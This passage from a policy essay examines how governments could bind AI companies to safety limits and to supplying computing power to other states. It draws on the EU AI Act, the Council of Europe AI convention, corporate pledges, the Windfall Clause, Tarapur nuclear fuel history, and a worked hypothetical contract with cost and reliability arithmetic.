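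Most treaties apply to companies through national law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But governments can also write duties for companies into a treaty itself. A 1969 convention on oil pollution makes a ship's owner, usually a company, liable for damage from spilled oil. In 2014 the African Union adopted a protocol that would let an African court try companies for crimes such as corruption and trafficking in hazardous waste, though it needs 15 ratifications to take effect and has very few. Investment treaties give companies rights, including the right to take a government to arbitration, so it would be odd if international law could never give them duties.

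The oil convention binds shipowners without their consent. It works because owners of large tankers must carry insurance and victims can claim compensation in their national courts. An AI treaty would also need courts with some power over the company's money or property. Seabed mining contracts avoid part of this problem because the companies sign them.

Governments have struggled to agree even on a treaty that would bind companies indirectly, through states. Since 2014 they have been negotiating a United Nations treaty on business and human rights, which would require states to ensure that companies respect those rights throughout their supply chains. A week of talks in Geneva in October 2026 produced only a new timetable, with the next draft due in February, according to taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*. South Africa, China, Saudi Arabia and others want to cover only transnational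 companies. The European Union, Britain and Brazil want to cover every company, partly to prevent unfair competition. China and the Gulf states are trying to protect their state-owned companies, taz reports.

The negotiators also disagree about whether victims may sue only where the harm happened or also where the company has its headquarters. This would matter for AI because a Kenyan patient harmed by an American model might win in Nairobi but struggle to collect from a company with no office or bank account there.

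For now, companies have only the UN's voluntary Guiding Principles, although Germany and the EU have since made some of these expectations legal duties. On 23 November the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for a binding instrument, according to ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026). He cited figures showing that about 70 per cent of large companies publicly commit to responsible conduct, but only 10 per cent commit to making amends for harm they cause.

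### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI also leaves governments much discretion over how to deal with companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Under Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

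If a city hires an AI company to decide who receives housing benefit, the convention's obligations cover that work in full. If the company sells a similar system to a bank, the government can choose a lighter approach. According to the explanatory report, also published by the Council of Europe (2024), this may include voluntary measures instead of new legislation. The drafters expected governments that chose this lighter approach to develop it over time.

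The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the organisation's AI convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's scope to the circumstances in which governments negotiated it. The United States, which is not a member of the Council of Europe, took part in the talks and pressed for leeway in how the treaty would apply to private companies. It signed on the day the treaty opened for signature, but might not have signed a stricter text.

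The convention excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, so a frontier model would usually fall outside it during training, when someone could already steal the weights.

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists 21 signatories to the convention as of 23 October 2026, including Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. The convention needs four more ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states.

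Three signatories had declared how they would cover private actors. Norway said it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, and Ukraine said it would take other measures. The EU said it would rely on its AI Act for companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, as the European Commission (2025) had proposed. The EU's declaration would therefore usually not cover how an American company treats its Kenyan customers.

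A recipient state could not use the convention to obtain AI. The parties undertake to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they do not promise anyone models or computing power. They are only "encouraged" to help other states act consistently with the convention.

### Foreign companies in the European market

A government does not need the consent of a company or its home state to set conditions for selling in its territory. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the regulators.

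Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts many open-source models from the first two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

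The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that thresholds for individual models soon go out of date. Many such thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained important abilities in later stages of training. He would instead regulate the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The Commission can partly correct for an outdated threshold by designating a model below it as a systemic risk.

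Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice that independent experts completed in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, so its refusal matters less than refusing to sign an ordinary voluntary code would. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. The code partly addresses this objection, because companies that follow the safety chapter must assess the risk of losing control of a model.

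The EU has good reasons to use access to its market to make AI safer. Its own people benefit, and its regulators can examine the products sold there. A company that makes a model safer for Europeans may also sell that version elsewhere, because maintaining two versions is expensive. Users in Kenya, for example, might then get a safer model without their government having to negotiate for it.

A duty to supply Kenya would be much harder to defend. When computing power is scarce, a company that reserves some for Kenyan hospitals has less to sell in Europe, where customers might wait longer or pay more. The Commission would have to check deliveries in a country where it has no inspectors. The company's home state might also complain under trade law that the condition had nothing to do with the product sold in Europe. The EU could still impose such a duty, much as Knowledge Ecology International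 proposes for pandemic medicines, but European governments would have to justify any longer waits or higher prices to their voters.

Companies can respond by withholding products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Few companies would give up the whole European market, but each new condition gives them another reason to delay a release there. If the US government banned an export, as it did in June 2026, the company would have to obey the ban regardless of what the EU required.

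### Pledges made in Seoul and Washington

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four others joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it, which weakens the promise. Several had not published a framework when the Paris summit opened, and the commitments included no penalty.

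The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, has fewer signatories. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese company.

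The six companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator must each check that these controls work. An independent board committee must receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

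The accord's commitment to an outside audit is firmer than the Seoul text, which let companies decide when to involve independent evaluators. But the accord does not commit companies to stop work on a model that is too dangerous. It also does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will develop standards at their own meetings. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and the four commitments do not require it to publish the results.

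The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

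Voluntary pledges can have legal effects. Customers or investors might sue a company for deception if it falsely told them that an auditor had approved its model. Legislators can also base laws on pledges. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as many of them had promised in Seoul. The requirement was probably easier to pass because several developers already had one.

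Ball's proposal would give companies a better reason to accept outside supervision. Governments would authorise private bodies to certify developers that chose to join. Certified companies would be protected from some lawsuits when customers misused their models, so losing certification would be expensive. However, victims of misuse would lose some of their legal claims. The protection would also mean little in Kenya, because an American law could not stop a Kenyan court from hearing a case. Ball designed the scheme for safety, but a home state could also require companies to supply recipient states as a condition of certification.

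The Seoul signatories promised to use frontier AI to help address the world's greatest challenges, but neither they nor the White House signatories promised any country a particular amount of AI or a particular price.

### Companies as negotiators

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, think companies should take part in the negotiations. In "The AI Power Paradox" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), they argue that technology companies already exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital spaces they have built. Companies also understand their systems better than governments do, and would have to carry out many of the rules. An agreement made without them might be unworkable or out of date by the time it took effect.

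This argument is stronger for benefits than for restraints. A government can ban a dangerous experiment without consulting the company. But before promising another country two per cent of a company's computing power for ten years, it should find out whether the company can spare that much and at what price.

One objection is that companies would write their own rules. Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection AI, when he made the proposal. Established companies might favour expensive tests that keep out smaller rivals, or weak standards that their models already meet. Companies have gained considerable power under the private security code, where their directors can block most of the oversight board's decisions.

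Governments can take companies' advice without giving them this much power. The Council of Europe let 68 representatives of civil society and industry join its AI talks as observers. The International Labour Organization goes further. Each member country sends four voting delegates: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The organisation needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention, so employers, with a quarter of the delegates, cannot block one alone. Governments then decide whether to ratify it.

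Under an AI agreement, governments could vote on safety limits after hearing from the companies, while each company separately negotiated and signed a contract for whatever it had to supply. Some companies already make agreements with international bodies. In October 2026, Microsoft signed a framework cooperation agreement on human rights and AI with the Council of Europe, though this did not make it a party to the Council's AI convention.

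### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also promise money. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest that AI companies commit early to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The donation would rise in bands, like income tax, as a company's profit grew relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They published a longer report in 2020.

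In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). Its profit reaches the third band:

| Part of the profit | Amount in the band | Share donated | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world product | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| From 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
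| Whole profit | $5,000 billion | 9.8% on average | $488.12 billion |

A fourth band would take half of any profit above 10 per cent of world product. If ten billion people shared the donation in the example equally, each would receive about $49 that year. With a world product of $120 trillion and a smaller profit of $300 billion, the company would donate only $1.8 billion.

**Shareholders.** Investors might object that managers had given away their money. American courts usually let managers make charitable gifts that could benefit the company, and judge such decisions by what managers could have known at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $649 million, assuming a 1 per cent chance of the profit in their example. Discounting at exactly 10 per cent a year gives roughly $1 billion instead. A large technology company could afford either amount. O'Keefe and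 colleagues compare the clause to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which cost little at the time and later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

This defence weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so companies can justify signing most easily while hardly anyone expects one. If the chance were 20 per cent, the expected cost would be 20 times as high, or about $13 billion on their figures, and an earlier windfall would raise it further.

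OpenAI made a similar promise in its own corporate structure. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised any surplus to its non-profit parent. It removed the caps when it reorganised in October 2025, and the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company. A contract with an independent trustee would be harder to undo, because the trustee would have to agree. But it would need careful drafting, because American courts often refuse to enforce a simple promise of a gift. To address this, several companies could exchange promises and give the trustee the right to sue.

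A company could not cancel the contract by moving abroad. If the contract provided for arbitration, the trustee could ask courts in more than 170 countries to enforce the award under the 1958 New York Convention. The company could more easily move its profits by licensing the model cheaply to an affiliate that had not signed, or spend so much on new data centres that it reported little profit. To prevent this, the contract would have to count the profits of the whole corporate group and follow the model to any new owner. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and accounting tricks, and admit that the clause probably could not stop a company that deliberately ignored its commitments.

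**Bankruptcy.** If a company signs the contract in 2027 and goes bankrupt in 2030, an American bankruptcy court might let it abandon the contract and sell its model free of the obligation. A rival could then buy the model and make a fortune from it in 2035. The contract's trustee could claim damages, but would struggle to prove in 2030 that a windfall was coming. A legal charge over the model, like a mortgage on a house, would protect the trustee better, but lenders might then raise the company's borrowing costs or refuse to lend.

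Governments could tax extreme profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. But a tax needs a political majority, whereas companies can adopt the clause voluntarily. Most tax revenue also stays in the country that collects it. The clause could send money abroad, though its designers have not settled who would receive it. A recipient state would have to accept limits on AI now in return for money that might not arrive until 2060, if at all.

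## What the cases share, where they differ, and one AI promise worked through

In most of the ten cases, governments made the promise and companies had to do much of the work. The companies had very different reasons to cooperate.

| Case | Who promised | Who had to perform | What bound the company | What it lost by refusing | How it failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Anthropic, to its customers; no government promised access | Anthropic | US export law | It risked fines and prosecution | Anthropic obeyed within hours; users lost two models for 18 days |
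| Tarapur fuel | The United States | The US government and Edlow, the exporter | An export licence | Only the business; Edlow was willing to ship | A later US law stopped supply, and France took over |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Member states | Chemical companies | National laws | Fines, prosecution or export rights | Inspections continue, but nearly a third of members cannot show full laws |
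| Deep seabed mining | Member states and the Authority | Mining companies | A sponsor's laws and a contract with the Authority | Its seabed contract | No royalties yet; The Metals Company turned to Washington |
| Montreux Document and company code | Governments and guard companies | Guard companies | Purchasing rules and membership | Large US contracts | Many firms joined; Wagner stayed out |
| Kimberley Process | Participating governments | Traders and customs officers | National bans on uncertified stones | Legal markets | It covers nearly all production, but smuggling continues |
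| WHO flu contracts | Manufacturers | Manufacturers | Contracts with WHO | New virus samples | Companies mostly paid; no flu pandemic has tested the vaccine pledges |
| Patent licences, guaranteed purchases and COVAX | Companies, donors and COVAX | Manufacturers | Licences and purchase contracts | Sales and subsidies | Licences and subsidies delivered; COVAX missed its 2021 target by more than half |
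| Certified home states (untested AI proposals) | Home states | AI companies | Operating licences | Foreign markets or chips | Untested |
| Direct rules and pledges for AI companies | The EU and the companies | AI companies | EU law or their own word | EU fines; little under the pledges | EU enforcement began in August 2026; the Windfall Clause is untested |

### Restraint and delivery

Governments restrained companies best when they controlled something the companies needed and could not easily get elsewhere, such as an export licence or access to a market. Restraint was weakest where companies had an alternative. The Metals Company could apply to Washington instead, and Wagner had customers who did not care about the code.

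Penalties did much less to deliver benefits. The best results came from companies that wanted the business, with donors or buyers paying part of the cost. Dr. Reddy's had outside support for its $40 HIV injections, and the makers of pneumococcal vaccine earned double for early doses. Money alone was not enough for COVAX, because it paid later than richer buyers and the Indian government stopped its main supplier's exports.

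Gilead's licences came closest to combining restraint with supply. The manufacturers must track every pack and may sell only in the listed countries, and they supply the medicine cheaply. But tracking protects Gilead's own sales in richer markets, so the company had a strong commercial reason to insist on it. The 1963 Tarapur agreement also combined restraint with supply, but it restrained India rather than a company. No government in the ten cases made an unwilling company both limit dangerous conduct and supply other countries.

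An AI bargain would therefore probably need a licence to control what the companies do and a paid contract to get them to deliver.

### A promise of 5 per cent

In this hypothetical example, a home state has three licensed developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. It promises ten recipient states 5 per cent of the computing capacity the companies use to run their models, at cost, for ten years. In return, the recipients agree not to train frontier models.

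The companies run their models on a million AI chips: 600,000 at Alder, 300,000 at Birch and 100,000 at Cedar. The recipients' share is 50,000 chips, or 5,000 for each state. The chips stay in data centres in the home state.

In plain words, the clauses might be:

1. In every hour, each developer reserves 5 per cent of the chips on which it runs models for the recipients.
2. The recipients may use these chips for any model the developer sells to other customers, or for an openly published model of their choice. They may not train frontier models on them.
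3. The recipients pay what the chips cost to run, as an independent auditor calculates it, and never more than the market price.
4. Each developer signs a contract with the recipients' joint buying office. The home state also makes these terms a condition of the developer's operating licence.
5. The home state guarantees the result. If a licensed developer reserves too few chips, the state must find the rest or pay for them.
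6. The home state may block supply only for a stated security reason. It must give 30 days' notice, except in an emergency, and hear an appeal.
7. A developer may withdraw a model for safety if it withdraws it from all its customers. It must offer its next-best model within two days.
8. Anyone who buys a developer, its models or its data centres must take over its duties.
9. The home state deposits one year of the recipients' payments in a bank abroad. The recipients may draw on this money after seven days without supply.
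10. The recipients may also buy from other countries. After 90 days without supply, they may suspend their own limits on training.

The first clause counts hours because a developer could otherwise meet a yearly average with chips that its paying customers leave idle at night. The clauses also need to define when a delay becomes a failure. India was supposed to get Tarapur's fuel on demand, and the two governments agreed on a delivery schedule only in 1976. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, later complained that some delays "almost amount to default", according to the Lok Sabha's parliamentary record *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). Under clause 9, the recipients would not have to argue over whether a delay amounted to default.

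The second clause lets the recipients run openly published models so that they depend less on the three companies. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), which examines public computing programmes for scientists, warns that subsidised API access brings in more users but "deepens the asymmetry" between them and the provider. It recommends openly published models and regional computing centres instead. The reserved chips would only partly address this concern, because they would still be in the home state.

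### Calculating and auditing "at cost"

Here is what one chip might cost to run for a year. The figures are invented.

| Item | Yearly cost per chip |
|---|---|
| Chip and server, $30,000 spread over five years | $6,000 |
| Building and cooling | $1,200 |
| Electricity | $800 |
| Staff, repairs and networks | $1,000 |
| Total | $9,000 |

The recipients would pay $450 million a year for all 50,000 chips, or $45 million per recipient. If the developers could otherwise sell the same capacity for $18,000 a chip per year, they would give up $450 million a year in profit.

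Accounting choices could greatly change the bill. If a developer spread the price of its chips over three years instead of five, the yearly cost of a new chip would rise to $13,000. If the three companies spent $10 billion a year on research and training and charged the recipients 5 per cent of it, the bill would more than double, to $950 million.

The contract should settle at the start whether the price includes training costs. Developers could fairly argue that it should, since without training there would be no model to run. Recipients would point to the NPT, which excluded research and development from the charge for peaceful nuclear explosions. If the price is meant to be a benefit, excluding training costs is the better choice, since ordinary customers already pay for training in the market price.

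When a developer rents chips from an independent data centre, the cost is the rent, including the data centre's profit. When it rents them from a company in its own corporate group, the auditor should use that company's costs, because the group could otherwise hide a profit in the rent. Recipients would also pay for reserved chips that they leave idle, so a developer that resells this idle time should credit the recipients for it.

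The recipients should choose the auditor from a list that both sides accept. The auditor would need to see invoices, electricity bills and records of how many chips were running, but not the models' weights or training methods. Chemical weapons inspectors work under similar limits. Electricity is a useful check because a developer can't run 100,000 chips on enough power for only 60,000. If the auditor found an overcharge, the developer would refund it with interest.

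A developer has little reason to waste money on these chips, because the same data centres serve its paying customers. The auditor would mainly have to check how the developer divided shared costs between those customers and the recipients.

### The home state blocks exports

In the fourth year, officials learn that Alder's newest model is unusually good at hacking, and they forbid foreigners to use it. Clause 6 lets them do this at once in an emergency.

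If the ban covers only one model, the recipients can switch to another. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available in June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But the law firm warns that a customer may have to review and validate a different model before using it, which a hospital should do in advance. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, recommends regularly testing whether security-critical work can be switched to openly published models on domestic computers.

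The recipients also need compensation that increases with the length of the interruption. Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day interruption in June fell into a gap in ordinary contracts, which typically give customers credits for short outages and may let them leave after very long ones. The firm suggests notice and lower fees first, then help moving to another model, and finally a right to end the contract.

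None of this would help much if the home state banned all remote access, because the reserved chips are on its territory. Computing time also can't be stored the way India stored fuel. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features of the models that concern it, which would give the recipients some warning but would not replace the chips.

### A company raises its price

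Birch raises its commercial prices by half, but the recipients' price stays the same because it depends on Birch's costs. If a competitor's price falls below Birch's costs, the recipients pay the lower market price under clause 3. The price ceiling for pneumococcal vaccine was not linked to the market in this way.

However, the clauses fix only the price of a chip, so the price of an answer could still rise. If Birch's next model needs ten times as much computing for each answer, a recipient that got a billion answers a year for $45 million would get 100 million answers for the same money, and Birch would have kept its promise. The recipient could stay with the older model only if Birch still maintained it. The contract could require Birch to maintain each model for two years after replacing it, but Birch would want payment for keeping engineers on a product that few other customers used.

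### A model is withdrawn for safety

Cedar discovers that its model can help people make a biological weapon and withdraws the model from everyone. Under clause 7, the recipients get Cedar's next-best model.

An AI regulator could leave older models running while it investigated a new one, much as American aviation regulators let Mexican airlines keep their existing flights. Because the home state promised capacity rather than a particular model, the recipients would also keep their chips and could use them for an openly published model.

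The home state should not have to compensate the recipients for a genuine withdrawal. If it faced a large payment each time, it might press Cedar to leave a dangerous model running. The recipients would therefore bear some of the loss. They would also be unprotected if the same fault affected Cedar's older models, or if Cedar restored the model with stricter filters that rejected legitimate medical questions. Spencer Fane advises customers to settle in their contracts whether government-required safeguards count as a material change in the service.

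### A company moves or is sold

Birch moves its business to a country outside the agreement and gives up its licence. The two remaining developers have 700,000 chips, so 5 per cent is now 35,000. The recipients have lost 15,000 chips, but the home state has kept its promise, because it promised a percentage of whatever its licensed developers had.

The agreement therefore needs a minimum number of chips as well as a percentage. To keep supplying 50,000 chips, the home state would have to get just over 7 per cent of the remaining capacity and pay Alder and Cedar for the extra.

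The seabed mining case suggests that the recipients need a contract with the company itself, and the Windfall Clause suggests using arbitration to enforce it. A tribunal could order Birch to pay damages, and the recipients could ask courts in other countries to collect the money. But the government of Birch's new home country could forbid the company to supply the recipients.

In a sale, the home state could refuse to transfer the licence until the buyer signed the supply contract. This would work less well if Birch went bankrupt, because a court might let the buyer take the company's models without its obligations.

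### A new government repeals the law

At the end of the fourth year, a new government repeals the licence condition and abandons the guarantee. The recipients still have their contracts with the developers, unless the new law forbids the developers from honouring them.

India's protests over Tarapur show how little a good legal argument may achieve. India had asked the United States for assurances of uninterrupted supply. Washington formally replied that the agreement made such assurances unnecessary, but informally indicated that further deliveries would be difficult, according to the 1981 parliamentary record. Narasimha Rao told parliament the following year that a 1978 law could not affect a 1963 agreement. The Americans answered that Congress would not agree, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982).

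Because of Tarapur, India later sought and obtained a sovereign guarantee from Russia of fuel for the whole life of some new reactors, according to Industrial Info Resources. Clause 5 is a similar guarantee. A later government could break it, but would owe compensation, and other countries might trust that government less.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a technical lock. AI chips would enforce a set of rules, and changing the rules would require digital signatures from several states, so even a powerful government could not easily abandon them alone. Nobody has tested such a system on a worldwide scale, and according to the paper itself, it could be abused. The lock might also stop the home state from diverting the recipients' chips to other uses, but it could not make anyone pay for the electricity to run them.

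The deposit would cover only one of the six remaining years. The recipients could also suspend their limits on training after 90 days, much as India threatened to reprocess its American fuel. Most could not train a frontier model soon, but the new government might still worry about the few that could.

### The arithmetic of dependence

The recipients need three parties to perform every year. The state has to keep the law and the guarantee in force, the regulator has to approve the exports, and the company has to run the service. Suppose each does its part in 90 per cent of years, independently of the others. The chance that all three perform in a given year is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent.

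Over ten years, the recipients could expect about seven good years, with only a 4 per cent chance that all ten would be good. For the chance of a good year to reach 90 per cent, each party would have to perform in about 96.5 per cent of years.

Tarapur shows that approval does not guarantee delivery. More than two years after President Carter authorised two fuel shipments, Narasimha Rao told parliament that only one had arrived.

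| Arrangement | Years in which it works |
|---|---|
| One developer, its home state and its regulator | 73% |
| Three developers in one home state, all delivering in full | 59% |
| Three developers in one home state, at least one delivering | 81% |
| One developer at home and a fully independent one abroad, at least one delivering | 93% |
| The same two developers, with a crisis that stops both in 5 per cent of years | 88% |
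| One developer, with cash that buys a substitute in half of the bad years | 86% |

These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody knows how often governments and AI companies would keep such promises. The assumption of independence is especially doubtful. If a frontier model helped criminals shut down a power grid, the government might ban exports, the regulator might suspend licences and the companies might withdraw their models, all within a day. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 within two weeks.

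If shared crises always made all three parties fail in the same years, the service would work in 90 per cent of years instead of 73. But then a second developer in the same country would add nothing, since it would fail in those years too.

A supplier in another country helps more, as long as the same rules don't stop both suppliers. A few months before its arrangement to supply Tarapur ended in October 1993, France indicated that it might extend the arrangement if India joined the NPT, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). The Indian magazine Frontline wrote in 2006 that China had reportedly sent 30 tonnes of fuel in 1994–95 and that Russia had supplied 50 tonnes in 2001. Russia could not resume deliveries for several years because other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules, objected. If the United States and its allies coordinated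 their controls on AI, they could similarly limit what their companies sell.

The second supplier also needs its own agreement with the recipients. France supplied Tarapur under the 1963 American agreement, and Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, an advocacy brief, argued that the United States could therefore suspend the French deliveries. A recipient should also be able to move its software easily. For public computing schemes, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends portable workloads, meaning programs that can run on different operators' computers.

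A cash deposit helps only if someone is free to sell. Tarapur's two original reactors ran at half power for many months because India could not buy uranium on the world market, as World Nuclear News' *Russia signs fuel supply contract with India* (2009) reported. The amount matters too. The $450 million deposit equals a year's payments at cost, but it would buy only six months of the same capacity at the commercial price of $18,000 a chip, and even less if a crisis had sent other customers looking for chips at the same time.
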